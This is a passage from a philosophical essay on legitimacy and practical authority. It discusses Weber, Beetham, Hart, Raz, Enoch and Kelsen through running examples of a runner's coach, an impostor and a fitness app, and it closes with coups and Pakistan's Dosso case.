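Even if Joseph Smith was a swindler, his authority was legitimate in Weber's sense, and so was that of the impostor who coached Mara's team with a forged letter. This implication seems more troubling for a government than for a running club. If a government controls every school and broadcaster for forty years and convinces nearly everyone that it has a right to rule, Weber's definition makes it legitimate, and more thorough indoctrination makes it more legitimate.

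In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) calls Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Later social scientists adopted Weber's definition and explained people's beliefs by how those beliefs had spread. That made it easy to treat legitimacy as something governments produce. Seymour Martin Lipset, for example, defined it as a political system's capacity "to engender and maintain the belief" that its institutions are the most appropriate ones. Beetham says this view, taken to its conclusion, would mean that the communist regimes of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 because their public relations were poor. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin complained that Weber had made it impossible to understand how anyone could judge legitimacy by rational, objective standards.

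The usual reply is that Weber was explaining why some systems of rule last, not justifying them. Maurer and Lau stress his interest in stable social orders, and add that people can recognise a command as a command without thinking its content is right. This reply seems correct as far as it goes. A doctor who records that a patient trusts a faith healer has not endorsed the healer. Weber's use of "legitimate" is a similar kind of report, though another word might have caused less confusion.

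Beetham accepts that social scientists should not become moral philosophers, but he argues that Weber's definition leads to bad social science. Researchers who record only whether people believe in a regime cannot explain why they believe in it at one time and not at another, so mass protests will always surprise them. Weber's defenders answer that people have grounds for their beliefs and that a good researcher would study those grounds. Beetham has some sympathy with this answer, and could perhaps have had more, because Weber did say that charismatic leaders lose their followers when they stop delivering benefits and that traditional chiefs get into trouble when they break with custom. Beetham's criticism seems to fit Lipset better than Weber.

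Beetham proposes a different definition. On his view, a system of power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people involved, whether or not they have noticed. He gives three criteria, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

1. Those in power acquired it, and use it, according to established rules.
2. Beliefs that the rulers and the ruled share can justify those rules.
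3. The ruled have shown their consent by what they do, for example by voting or swearing an oath. Their motives don't matter.

Beetham's main example is the British electoral system. He argued in 1991 that it was losing legitimacy because election results had drifted further and further from the parties' shares of the vote, in a country where people believed in representation. This loss began before the public acknowledged it and without any change in what people believed, so a survey asking voters whether they thought the system legitimate would have missed it. Ingold and Paul (2014), in *Multiple Legitimitäten*, draw on Beetham to distinguish three dimensions of legitimacy and call Weber's typology incomplete and incoherent.

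The two definitions give different answers about the impostor. He was illegitimate from the first morning by Beetham's first criterion, because the club never appointed him. Beetham's definition is better here because it explains why his position was always fragile.

Beetham's account does less to solve the problem of indoctrination. His second criterion uses the beliefs that people actually have, because he wanted to understand particular societies rather than judge them by universal standards. The government that spent forty years teaching its citizens what to think may also have taught them what makes a government legitimate. If it follows its own rules and holds well-attended elections, it could do well on all three criteria. Beetham's criteria can therefore be used to criticise rulers who fall short of their subjects' standards, but they are much less useful for criticising rulers who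 taught their subjects those standards.

### Applying Weber's test

Weber's account gives a factual test for legitimate domination. Are there commands, and do people obey them because they think the commands are valid?

Mara's coach has legitimate domination in Weber's sense, and so does the impostor for as long as the runners believe in him. Her employer gives her a command that she doesn't think is valid, so he has domination over her without legitimacy. Her friend and her doctor don't have domination over her, because her friend gives no commands and her doctor only gives advice.

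The app's maker fails on the first question. Suppose the app began sending Mara a message every morning that read "Time to run!" This is phrased as a command, but if she slept through it, she would probably think she had missed a run, not that she had disobeyed someone. The maker would still have no domination over her, even if it could reliably change what its users want. That would change if she came to treat the app as a master she had to obey, as some users might treat a chatbot. The maker could test for this by telling all its users to run at five instead of six, without giving a reason, and seeing how many thought they had to.

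## What does a command add to a person's reasons?

If an app tells people to run at five and they take the message as an order, they think it gives them a reason to run then, even though they have learned nothing new about running and five o'clock is no healthier than six. H. L. A. Hart tried to work out what kind of reason this is in his 1982 essay "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons", published in Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997).

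### What a commander intends

Hart started from Jeremy Bentham, who treated a command as a statement about the speaker's wishes. For Bentham, "Kill the robber" was short for "My will is that you kill the robber". Hart thought this was a mistake, because someone who says "Shut the door" implies that he wants it shut but doesn't state it, and what he says is neither true nor false.

Bentham was right that a command is a way for one rational being to communicate with another. Shouting "Boo!" makes a person jump whether or not she works out why someone shouted. If someone tells her that her house is on fire, she goes home because of the fire. But a man who commands her to jump wants her to recognise that he wants her to jump, and wants this to be at least part of her reason for jumping.

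Requests and invitations work in this way too. To find out what is special about commands, Hart turned to Hobbes, who wrote that a man commands when he says "do this" "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Hart took this to mean that a commander wants his will to replace the hearer's own thinking about whether to act. He does not offer his words as one consideration among others, even the weightiest, because the hearer would then still have to weigh the pros and cons herself. Hart called reasons of this kind "peremptory", a word that came into English from Roman law, where it applied to steps in a case that ended further argument.

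Hart also introduced the idea of a content-independent reason. Usually a reason is connected to the act it supports. Mara shuts the window because she is cold, and being cold would not be a reason to water the plants. But whether a conductor tells her to play louder or to move her chair, he intends her reason to be that he said so.

These intentions can fail, since Mara may weigh the conductor's instruction like any other suggestion, or ignore it. Hart thought this was why commanders so often add threats. A threat is meant to give the hearer a reason that outweighs the others when she deliberates. It is a fallback in case she does not accept the order as peremptory, and it is all that Mara's employer has in case (b). Hart thought that people who concentrate on sanctions miss what is most distinctive about commands.

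Some commanders do not want obedience. Hart imagined a sadistic sergeant-major who gives a forgetful recruit one order after another, hoping the recruit will slip up and give him an excuse for punishment. Hart thought that insincere commands like these depend on the existence of sincere ones. The recruit can't tell sincere orders from insincere ones, and he presumably has to obey both if the sergeant-major has authority over him.

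Hart thought a group already has the main elements of practical authority, as opposed to coercive power, when it generally accepts somebody's words as peremptory and content-independent reasons. His account of legal powers also begins with this acceptance. Acceptance is more than a habit of obedience, because people who accept the orders may also use them to judge one another's behaviour. Their motives vary. Some think the orders are good for everyone, some were brought up to obey, and some find it too dangerous to calculate each time whether they could get away with disobeying.

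Like Weber, Hart was describing what people accept. The runners might accept everything the impostor says as peremptory and still have no real reason to do it. Hart knew that critics would ask how an order, which is only a human invention, could be a reason unless there were some further reason to follow it. He replied that a judge may accept a legislature's enactments just because she has sworn to, or because she wants to carry on an established practice, without believing that the legislature is morally legitimate. He admitted that many readers would find it paradoxical that, on his view, a judge's statements about people's legal duties need not bear directly on those people's own reasons. His reply may explain why judges apply the law, but it doesn't help Mara decide whether to get up.

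### Threats and requests can be content-independent too

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and Hart's student, pointed out that threats, offers, requests and promises also give content-independent reasons. Wolff's thief could tell him to hand over his wallet or to lie on the floor, and Wolff's reason for complying would be the gun in both cases. The thief has no authority over Wolff, so content-independence can't be enough for authority.

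The thief's order isn't peremptory for his victim, who is free to work out whether the gun is a toy, so peremptoriness looks like the better mark of authority. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, illustrates peremptoriness with an example from an office. If a coworker asks you to come to a meeting, you have a reason to go, but your other work may well outweigh it. If your boss orders you to come, the order settles what your job requires, however busy you are.

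An order also tends to offend people when the speaker has no standing to give it. In Adams's example, a stranger walks up to a smoker in the street and says "Stop smoking!" The smoker may agree that smoking is bad for her and still question the stranger's right to tell her to stop.

### Raz's pre-emptive reasons

Raz described what the boss's order does more exactly, using the idea of exclusionary reasons, which he introduced in 1975. These are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Moore reports in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz called this the central new idea in his book *Practical Reason and Norms*. Hart acknowledged that without Raz's work he would not have seen how important Hobbes's remark was.

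According to Raz, an authority's order is both a content-independent reason to do something and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the considerations for or against doing it. He called this combination a pre-emptive reason.

Mara's run shows how it works. At six on a wet morning, three things bear on whether she should go. The run would make her fitter, which counts +4. It is raining, which counts −3, and she is tired, which counts −2:

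4 − 3 − 2 = −1

Without the coach's order, Mara's reasons total -1, so she should stay in bed. If the order were simply one more reason, worth +2, the total would be +1 and she should run, but slightly heavier rain would be enough to change that. On Raz's account, the order excludes the rain and her tiredness from the count, leaving only the +4 for running. The rain could then get much heavier without changing what she should do.

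The order does not exclude every reason. If Mara has injured her ankle, and running on it counts −6, that reason still counts, because a coach's authority does not normally extend to making people run on injuries. The total is then 4 − 6 = −2, and she should stay in bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for a manager, whose order may exclude an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the fact that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Raz thought that states claim much more than managers do, namely that their laws exclude every competing reason except those the laws themselves allow people to consider.

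The sum is simplified, because Raz's pre-emptive reasons exclude considerations both for and against an act. The coach has presumably thought about fitness already, so Mara would count it twice if she added it to the order. Strictly speaking, the +4 for fitness should be removed too, which leaves the order as her reason to run. She could therefore have to turn up even for a session that would do nothing for her.

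Reasons that an order excludes keep their weight. The rain is as unpleasant as before, and Mara can lie there thinking about it. *The Domain of Authority* (Knowles, 2007) describes a soldier in a trench who is weighing up whether to advance when his officer orders him to. The soldier can still wonder whether advancing is a good idea, but his conclusion no longer decides what he ought to do.

In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) credits Raz's account with explaining why obligations seem to restrict our freedom. The coach's order makes it improper for Mara to skip the run because of the rain. The benefits to her heart do not, though they may be a very good reason to run.

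Other things besides authority can exclude reasons. In *What's the Problem with Political Authority?*, Maring (2016) recalls Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will put their son's interests above everything else when he chooses the boy's school. The cost of a boarding school is still a reason against it, but Colin has promised not to act on that reason. Maring thinks that a parent's dying wish or even a stranger's request might exclude reasons in the same way. Unlike Colin, who binds himself by promising, the coach binds somebody else by giving an order.

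Several philosophers think ordinary reasons can do what exclusionary reasons are supposed to do. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that exclusionary reasons have at most a narrow role, because reasons that outweigh others or stop them from counting at all are usually enough. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* concludes that exclusionary reasons are never needed when someone is deciding whether to comply with a rule.

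If the coach's order has a weight of +10, Mara should run in almost any weather. But she should also run on her injured ankle, since 4 + 10 − 3 − 2 − 6 = +3. A critic of Raz can reply that an injury disables the order, so that it counts for nothing. The total is then −7, and she should rest. With enough such adjustments, the critics can probably match Raz's answers about what to do. Raz's version still seems closer to how people think about orders, since Mara would normally ask whether the coach can make her run on a bad ankle, not how many points the order is worth.

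### Three ways of giving a reason

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch names three ways of giving someone a reason, and each does something different to Mara's sum.

When Mara's doctor tells her about her heart, the doctor gives her a reason in a purely epistemic sense. Mara had thought that fitness counted +1, and she now learns that it had counted +4 all along. Hart thought that an expert's word is peremptory in its own way, because people accept it without investigating for themselves, but he added that it does not oblige them to believe it.

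Her employer's threat is a case of triggering, because it changes the facts so that a reason she already had now applies. The threat adds a large positive number to the sum. Triggering need not be intentional. In Enoch's example, a grocer raises the price of milk and so gives her customers a reason to buy less, though she would presumably prefer them to buy as much as before.

Enoch calls the third way robust reason-giving. Requests are his main example, and he thinks commands probably belong here too. A speaker who tries to give a reason robustly has three intentions:

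1. He intends to give the hearer a reason, and lets her know this.
2. He intends her to recognise that intention.
3. He intends her reason to depend, in the right way, on her recognising it.

Enoch compares threats with warnings to show why blackmail is not also robust. "Leave or I'll kill you" gives someone a reason to leave, but so does "Leave or he'll kill you" from a kind stranger, and so would an alarm. The man who makes the threat succeeds completely even if his victim treats it only as information. A request, by contrast, can fail to work as intended even when the other person complies. Enoch imagines someone who does not care about a colleague's request to read a draft, but reads it because the head of department overheard and would be annoyed if he refused.

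Having the right intentions is still not enough for authority. David Estlund, who credits the example to John Deigh, imagined the petulant child of a brutal dictator ordering a minister to leave the palace. If the minister stays, the dictator will lose his temper and brutalise innocent people. The minister therefore ought to leave, just as the child intended. His reason is even content-independent, since he would have had the same reason to stand on one leg if the child had told him to. But the child has no authority over him, even under the dictator's own rules.

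The child's order matters only because of what it will cause the dictator to do. Maring points out that a mechanical device could replace the child, as long as it would harm the same people if the minister stayed. In Enoch's terms, the child has tried to give the minister a reason robustly, but has only triggered his existing reason to prevent terrible suffering. If the dictator lives for another twenty years, the minister may have a duty to do what the child says every day, but the child will gain no authority.

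According to Enoch, the coach can do what the child cannot only if Mara already has a reason to do what the coach tells her, within limits. Otherwise it would be a mystery why the coach's words count and a passer-by's don't. Enoch considers a way to avoid this conclusion, which is the view of some religious thinkers that to have an obligation simply is to be under God's command, so nobody needs a prior duty to obey God. He finds it impossible to believe anything similar about his own requests, and it is no easier to believe about a running coach. He therefore counts robust reason-giving as a kind of triggering that depends on a standing reason to do as a particular person intends. Raz's justification of authority is one attempt to explain where such a reason comes from.

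### Is it irrational to ignore the rain?

On the original figures, Mara should have stayed in bed. If she runs because the coach told her to, she acts against the balance of her own reasons, even though she knows it is raining. Heidi Hurd, who rejects practical authority, argues that this is irrational because a rational person acts on the balance of reasons, and a command cannot change that balance.

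Knowles wants to defend authority, but he agrees that no rational person could accept an order as peremptory if that meant obeying it regardless of its content. He mentions Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to another person. Some were visibly distressed, but they carried on because university staff in technicians' coats told them to.

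Knowles answers that every earthly authority has a limited domain. He borrows an example from John Locke, whose sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but cannot order him to hand over a penny. An order is peremptory only when it is clearly within the commander's domain. If there is real doubt, the person who receives it has to stop and think. This limit handles the case of Mara's ankle and explains what Milgram's volunteers should have asked themselves. It does not help when the coach makes a mistake within her domain, such as ordering a run on a morning when the rain and tiredness really do outweigh the benefits.

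Raz's reply in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) was that a clear mistake need not be a large one. The total of a long column of figures may be off by thousands, and nobody will find the error without adding the figures again. But if exactly one of the figures includes a fraction and the total is a whole number, anybody can see that the total is wrong, even if the error is tiny. Raz left open whether authorities can bind people to do things that are clearly wrong, but argued that even if they cannot, people could reject the clear mistakes without reopening every other question. Mara, for example, does not have to compare the rain with her fitness to see that she shouldn't run through a flooded underpass.

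This is a good answer to the worry that authority requires blind obedience. But under it, Mara still runs on mornings when the true total is −1 and nobody could tell without doing the sum. To defend that, Raz needs his further claim that people can do better overall by following an authority than by judging each case themselves.

People sometimes obey a command even when it is clearly mistaken. In a much-discussed example, a driver comes to a red light in a flat, empty desert, where she can see that there is nobody to endanger and nobody will ever know what she does. Gur (2011), in *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?*, agrees that she has at most a negligible reason to stop. But he thinks she may well stop, because law-abiding people have a settled disposition to obey without checking whether it does any good in the particular case. He also thinks there are good reasons to have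 this disposition, even if it occasionally leads people to do something pointless. Unlike an exclusionary reason, the disposition still lets people act on other considerations, so the driver could go through the light if her passenger were bleeding.

### Is content-independence too obscure?

Paul Markwick has argued in two papers against the notion of content-independent reasons. He remarked in passing that few people believe they have a reason to do something simply because the law says they must. Gur thinks part of the difficulty is that philosophers use the term for two different ideas.

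In the strong sense, the mere fact that someone has required an act is a reason to do it. In the weak sense, the reason comes from something other than the merits of the act, such as the fairness of the procedure that produced the rule. In Raz's example, a chess club's committee rules that members may bring at most three guests to social events. The rule binds the members because it is good for a committee to run the club's affairs, not because three guests are better than four. The same reason would apply if the committee had settled on five.

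Gur accepts that laws often give people content-independent reasons in the weak sense. He thinks the strong sense only describes how people treat the law when they act. A sign that says "Buckle up! It's the law" offers no further argument, and most readers don't look for one. But nobody can create a real reason just by saying something. This fits Enoch's view that a command works only if there is already some reason to do what the commander says.

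According to Maring, Sciaraffa's *On Content-Independent Reasons* (2008) holds that someone has a content-independent reason to do something if and only if another person's intention that she do it is a reason for her to do it. This would apparently rule out the cases of the thief and the dictator's child, since the reasons for complying with them are the gun and the dictator's temper. Raz's list, by contrast, included threats. Enoch isn't convinced by Sciaraffa's definition, though his own account of requests also relies on the speaker's intentions.

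*In Defense of Content-Independence* (Adams 2017) distinguishes the content of a command from its container. The content is what the coach tells Mara to do, and the container is the command itself. Mara's reason may depend on features of the container, such as who issued the command, without depending on the content.

None of these definitions should make content completely irrelevant. Maring observes that if an otherwise perfect legislature passed a law requiring people to draw and quarter petty thieves, nobody would have a moral reason to do it. Raz wrote that an authority's word would be a reason for many different acts, even contradictory ones, "within certain limits". For example, the coach can change the time of Mara's run but cannot give her a reason to rob a bank. With that qualification, the idea seems clear enough to use.

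### Changing the sum without an order

The app in case (e) gave Mara no order to recognise or accept. Say that months of running videos have made her look forward to her run, and that on a desire-based view of reasons this counts +2. Her sum is now:

4 + 2 − 3 − 2 = +1

Mara should run, as she should when the coach orders it. But the rain and her tiredness still count against running, and she is entitled to act on them. If the rain gets heavier and counts −5, the total drops to −1 and she can go back to sleep without disobeying anyone. If the coach had ordered her to run, the heavier rain would have made no difference to what she should do.

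In Enoch's terms, the app's maker has at most triggered a reason. Mara already had a reason to do what she would enjoy, and the maker changed what she enjoys, much as the grocer changed the price of milk. On a value-based view, the app has mostly changed Mara's motives and has hardly changed the sum of her reasons.

An app could also have an effect that looks like exclusion. If it showed Mara so many people running happily in the rain that she stopped considering the weather, she would behave just like a runner who had set the rain aside on the coach's orders. But the rain would still count −3, and nobody would have given her a reason not to act on it. Unlike the obedient runner, Mara would be making a mistake about her own reasons by overlooking the rain.

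Knowles adds that an authority's commands apply to people whatever they want. Advice to carry an umbrella gives a reason only to someone who wants to stay dry or look smart, but an order still applies to a child who says "I don't want to." If Mara gets bored with running in March, the coach's orders will still apply to her while she is on the team. The +2 from the app will be gone, and its maker will have to make her want to run again.

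## What is a normative power, and can it be seized?

Mara's coach can give her a duty by speaking, but the app's maker cannot. Philosophers call the coach's ability a normative power, which is the ability to change someone's duties, rights or permissions by an act done for that purpose. People also use normative powers when they make promises, sign wills or pass laws. The idea grew out of an argument about whether laws are anything more than threats.

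### The gunman and the bank clerk

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart attacked John Austin's theory that laws are general orders, backed by threats, from a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. The second chapter describes a gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money or be shot. On Austin's theory, a state differs from the gunman mainly in scale.

Hart replied in a later chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, that the clerk "was obliged" to hand over the money but did not "have an obligation" to do so. The claim that he was obliged is about his beliefs and motives. He thought he would be shot, and he paid to avoid it. An obligation does not depend on what anybody fears. A man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he is sure that nobody will come looking for him. In Hart's view, the obligation comes from a rule that people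 in his society use to criticise and pressure anyone who breaks it.

The gunman does not rely on any such rule. Owens remarks that bank robbers give orders but feel no need to present themselves as entitled to the money. If the clerk had pressed the alarm, his colleagues might have thought him reckless, but they would not have accused him of neglecting a duty to the gunman.

### Why a failed will is void

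Hart allowed that criminal laws at least look like orders backed by threats, but other laws look nothing like such orders. Suppose Mara's aunt wants to leave her a violin. English law requires two witnesses to a will, and the aunt finds only one. The will is void, so the violin goes to a cousin, but the aunt has not committed an offence and no court will fine her estate.

The rules about wills confer a power. Kramer (2023) explains in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* that duties apply to people whatever they want, while the requirements for using a power matter only to someone who wants to use it. Nobody has to make a will. Public officials have powers too, and it would be odd to describe their use as obedience. When a bill passes by a majority, the legislators who voted for or against it have neither obeyed nor disobeyed the rule about majorities.

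Hart rejected a possible defense of Austin, that voidness is just another punishment, which the law threatens to make people find a second witness. He compared it to football, where a player who misses the goal does not score, but this is not a penalty for bad kicking, and the scoring rules do not exist to stamp out every kick that isn't a goal. He also pointed out that a law against theft would still make sense if nobody were ever punished for breaking it, whereas a rule requiring witnesses would make no sense if wills without them were equally valid.

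Kramer mostly agrees but thinks Hart overstated the point. The law treats some contracts as void when one party is too young or of unsound mind, partly to discourage others from exploiting such people. For someone who hoped to buy a house cheaply from a confused old man, voidness works much like a sanction.

### Powers and their partners

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld worked out a vocabulary for these relations in 1913. He doubted that formal definitions of basic legal ideas were much use, so he set the ideas out in pairs. *Hohfeld on Rights* reproduces these pairs, two of which matter here.

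Someone with a power can change a person's legal position, and that person has a corresponding liability, meaning that she is exposed to the change. If Mara offers to sell a colleague her old bow for £500, he has the power to create a contract by accepting, and she has a liability to end up owing him the bow. A liability can be pleasant, as in Kramer's example of being open to receiving a gift from a rich and generous cousin.

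Someone has an immunity against a particular change when another party cannot make that change, and that party has a corresponding disability. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution gives Americans an immunity against losing certain liberties through an act of Congress, so Congress has the disability. If Congress voted to ban a religion, its statute would fail, as the aunt's will did, but the senators would not have committed a crime.

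Adams describes practical authority as a power, in Hohfeld's sense, over someone else's duties. The coach has a power to set the time of Mara's run, and Mara has a liability to acquire a duty to run then. Outside the coach's domain, the coach has a disability instead of a power, so an order to marry the club's goalkeeper would not give Mara a duty to do so.

### Running over a pedestrian

Hohfeld's definition has the awkward result that a careless driver exercises a power when she knocks down a pedestrian. She acquires a duty to compensate him and he acquires a right to the money, so she has changed both their legal positions. Murphy (2025) says in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise* that Raz noticed the same problem with assaulting someone and with moving house.

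Raz's solution was to look at why an act changes people's duties. On his narrower definition, an act exercises a normative power only if it changes duties because it is valuable for people to be able to change them that way when they want to. The driver exercises no such power. She has to pay because she was to blame for her victim's injury, not because it is valuable for drivers to be able to put themselves in debt to pedestrians. By contrast, if Mara signs a contract to play at a festival, the law holds her to it largely because it is valuable for musicians and festivals to be able to bind themselves.

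Even if the driver hit the pedestrian because she wanted to owe him money, she would not have exercised a normative power. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The ‘natural unintelligibility’ of normative powers*, cites similar examples from the philosopher H. A. Prichard. A person who hurts someone's feelings ought to try to soothe them, and a man who becomes a father ought to feed and educate the child. Even if the man had the child because he wanted those obligations, he would not have acquired them simply by declaring that he had them.

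The same duty can arise with or without a normative power. Adams points out that a pedestrian can give a driver a duty to stop by stepping onto a crossing. A traffic officer can give the driver the same duty by ordering him to stop. In Enoch's terms, the pedestrian only triggers a reason the driver already had, while the officer declares an intention to bind the driver.

Raz also required that a power produce its effect "normatively and not causally". If the app talked Mara into promising her sister that they would run a marathon together, it would have helped to cause her duty to run, but Mara would have created that duty through her own power to promise. Software that was very good at getting people to make promises could lead them to take on many new obligations without having a normative power over them.

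### What Raz added to Hart

Hart proposed that rules can confer powers as well as impose duties. He explained promising in the same way, since he thought a promise could bind only where rules already gave certain words that effect. Raz gave the narrower definition in 1972, in an exchange with Neil MacCormick where the phrase "normative power" seems to have first appeared. He also made the much bolder claim that some normative powers exist without any social rule.

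Raz held that to make a promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. Conventional wording makes this easier, but he thought people could promise without it. Two castaways from societies with no custom of promising could, in principle, still bind themselves to share their water.

Lewinsohn argues that two castaways could not create an obligation by declaring it if no convention gave their words that effect. A person can do one thing in order to bring about another only if he believes that the first might help bring about the second. Without a convention, it is hard to see why a castaway would think that saying the words could create an obligation, so he could not say them in order to create one. He could still reassure the other castaway or invite her to rely on him, and either might lead to an obligation, but he would not have created it by declaring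 it.

If Hart is right, we find out whether Mara's coach has a power by reading the club's rules and seeing whether people accept them. We then know what Mara's duties are according to the club, but not whether she has any real reason to care about them. Raz wanted an account of powers that actually change what people ought to do, and he needed a way to show that such powers exist.

### The wishful thinking objection

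Where there is no social rule to consult, Raz treated the value of having a power as enough to show that people have it. He wrote that promises bind "because it is desirable to make it possible for people to bind themselves".

Donald Regan objected in 1989 that this is an argument from "it would be good" to "it is". To use Thomas Nagel's example, it might be good if there were an afterlife, but that does not show that there is one. The argument also fails for ordinary legal powers. If a university's rules let the dean suspend students, the dean has that power, even if it would be better to give it to a committee.

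Raz replied that moral conclusions are different. He argued that if people have a duty to give to charity, they will give. Their giving is good, so it is right to conclude, other things being equal, that they have the duty. Murphy finds this reply puzzling. People give because they believe they have a duty, and they could believe that whether or not it was true. Even if the duty itself made them generous, its usefulness would not show that it existed. Murphy thinks Raz was treating morality as if it had a legislature. A legislator who argues that a rule would do good can then enact it, but a philosopher can't create a duty by making the same argument.

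Nagel, developing an idea of Frances Kamm's, defended this kind of reasoning in a more sophisticated way. Kamm holds that it is valuable in itself to be inviolable, meaning that others may not kill or use you even for very good ends. Nagel suggested that this value could be evidence that people really are inviolable, because the conclusion is about morality and not about facts like the afterlife. Murphy answers that he cannot separate the judgment that inviolability would be better for people from the judgment that they are entitled to it. He adds that if inviolability made the world better no matter what had it, a world that also had inviolable trees and cardboard boxes would be better still.

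Another reply appeals to rights of autonomy. A stranger who lets himself into Mara's flat while she is at a concert, sits quietly on the sofa and leaves has wronged her, though he has done no harm. The value of having a say over one's own home might explain her right. If that kind of explanation is acceptable for rights, it might be acceptable for powers too. Murphy thinks it is simpler to say that control over such things is part of being an autonomous person. He doubts that the power to promise is also part of being autonomous, since he can imagine people who make free choices but cannot bind their future selves.

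In one of Murphy's examples, Macdonald lowers a rope down a cliff to Jones, who is about to be cut off by the tide. Jones could have run along the beach to a path, but he waits for the rope. Macdonald must now hold on to it because of what will happen to Jones if Macdonald lets go. In another example, Bert and Kurt agree to help each other with their harvests. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him, so he calls the deal off before Bert has done anything or turned down other help. Bert has lost nothing, so if Kurt is still bound, the explanation seems to lie in how useful promising is to people in general. Murphy suspects that every plausible normative power has this kind of explanation.

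Other philosophers have looked for a position between Hart's and Raz's. Owens, as Murphy reads him, applies the argument from value only to practices that people already have. But he also holds that having an obligation implies nothing about what a person has reason to do, which is a serious drawback. Ruth Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers* (2020), abandons explanations of these powers that appeal to values or norms and looks for a metaphysical one.

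The objection seems sound against the simple version of Raz's argument, and it matters more for authority than for promises. After a civil war, it might be very useful for somebody to have the power to bind everyone in the country. But it would not follow that anybody had it, and nothing in the argument would indicate whether it belonged to a general, a bishop or the last elected president.

### How officials make a ruler

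In practice, the general may not wait for an answer. Suppose the impostor who coached Mara's team with a forged letter is found out but refuses to leave. He has the whistle and the keys to the changing room, but the club's rules give him no power to impose duties on anyone. Then suppose the committee does nothing, the treasurer starts to pay him, and the team captains pass on his orders and fine people who ignore them. After a year of this, it would be strange to deny that he is the coach.

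In Hart's theory of legal systems, legal powers come from rules, and those rules come from other people's use of their own powers. His example was a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. It is valid because the council made it under a minister's order, which is valid because the minister made it under a statute, which is valid because Parliament passed it. The chain ends in what Hart called a rule of recognition, which officials use to identify what counts as law. In Britain in 1961, the rule was roughly that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law.

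The rule of recognition exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise colleagues who do not. Nothing makes the rule itself valid. Hart thought that asking whether it was valid was like asking whether the metre bar in Paris, the standard by which people checked every other measure, was a metre long.

Hart gave two minimum conditions for a legal system. Ordinary people must generally obey the laws, whether from fear or for any other reason. Officials must accept the system's basic rules as shared standards for their own work. Hart admitted that a society in which only the officials accepted the rules might be like a flock of sheep on its way to the slaughterhouse, but he thought it would still have law.

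An army that seizes a parliament building therefore gains Parliament's power to legislate only when judges, tax collectors and police officers start treating its decrees as law. A general who could only frighten citizens into obeying would be in the gunman's position.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had reached a similar conclusion by another route. In his *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he imagined a group that tries to replace a monarchy with a republic by force. If people by and large begin to behave as the new order requires, lawyers will regard it as valid and its founders as lawmakers, but if the attempt fails, lawyers will regard them as traitors. Kelsen thought success was a condition of the new order's validity, but that the validity itself came from a "basic norm" that lawyers presuppose whenever they treat an effective constitution as binding. Unlike Hart's rule of recognition,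 which officials can be seen to follow, the basic norm is an assumption.

### Dosso's case

Judges have had to decide whether a coup succeeded. On 7 October 1958, President Iskander Mirza abolished Pakistan's constitution and declared martial law. The Supreme Court was due to hear *State v Dosso*, the case of a man whom a council of elders had convicted of murder. A lower court had ruled in Dosso's favour because the procedure violated the constitution's guarantee of equality before the law. On 27 October Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, relying on Kelsen, held that a successful coup was a legally recognised way to change a constitution. The guarantee had ended with the constitution, so Dosso could no longer rely on it. That night General Ayub Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out of office.

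The judges owed their powers to the constitution that Mirza had abolished. If that constitution was still in force, the coup was illegal, but if it was not, it is hard to say what entitled them to decide the question. Hart thought that courts sometimes answer the most fundamental questions first and get their authority to do so accepted afterwards.

Munir's use of Kelsen was doubtful. Kelsen was describing what lawyers assume about a regime that is already effective, not giving judges a reason to support one. Mirza's regime was twenty days old, and whether it would be effective depended partly on the judges, because a court can help a coup succeed even when it tries to report neutrally on whether it has succeeded.

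In 1972, the Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in a case that Asma Jilani brought after the martial law authorities detained her father. It held that General Yahya Khan, who had taken power in 1969, was a usurper. Yahya had already fallen by then, so the court, like Munir's, did not rule against a general who was still in power. It also upheld some of what Yahya's government had done, because cancelling three years of official acts would have caused chaos.

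Effective control can thus give someone real legal powers, as long as officials come to accept them. Marriages registered under Ayub Khan, for example, were legally valid. But the legal result may be the same whether officials accept a new ruler because they admire him, because they want to keep their pensions or because he has arrested their colleagues.

### Does success bring moral authority?

Terrible people can hold legal powers, but Adams argues that nobody can have genuine practical authority without justification. A person either has the power to bind others or does not, and only the claim to have it can be unjustified. If this is right, a usurper lacks moral authority rather than holding it illegitimately.

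Hobbes thought that any ruler able to keep order deserves obedience, including a usurper. On his view, and on the similar one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hume, the ruler's claim to obedience rests on the peace and public benefit he secures, so a general who seized power and then plunged the country into war would have no such claim.

A coup may also give people duties in the way the dictator's petulant child did. If soldiers will fire on any crowd that gathers after dark, Mara may have a duty not to call her friends into the square. But this duty would come from the danger to her friends, not from any value in generals being able to bind people by occupying radio stations, so by Raz's definition the general has not exercised a normative power over her.

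Consent might turn a ruler who is merely obeyed into one with a right to rule, but usurpers tend to count silence as consent. Lea Brilmayer imagined a window washer who swings into a boardroom, proposes a date for the next meeting and asks whether anyone objects. The directors' silence would not be consent, because he has no standing to ask. According to the encyclopedia, however, standing may not be needed where no authority exists yet, and even a ruler with only de facto authority could gain a real right to rule from people's silence if they could object without fear, a condition that would exclude most of the rulers who might want to use the argument.

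### Himma's case for force

Himma treats force as part of authority, whereas the discussion so far has suggested that it may come before authority but is no part of it. One of his conditions for an authoritative instruction is that the person who gives it has the power to impose her will on the people she instructs. An exiled president may have the better claim under the constitution, but if nobody at home obeys her, it does seem odd to call her an authority there.

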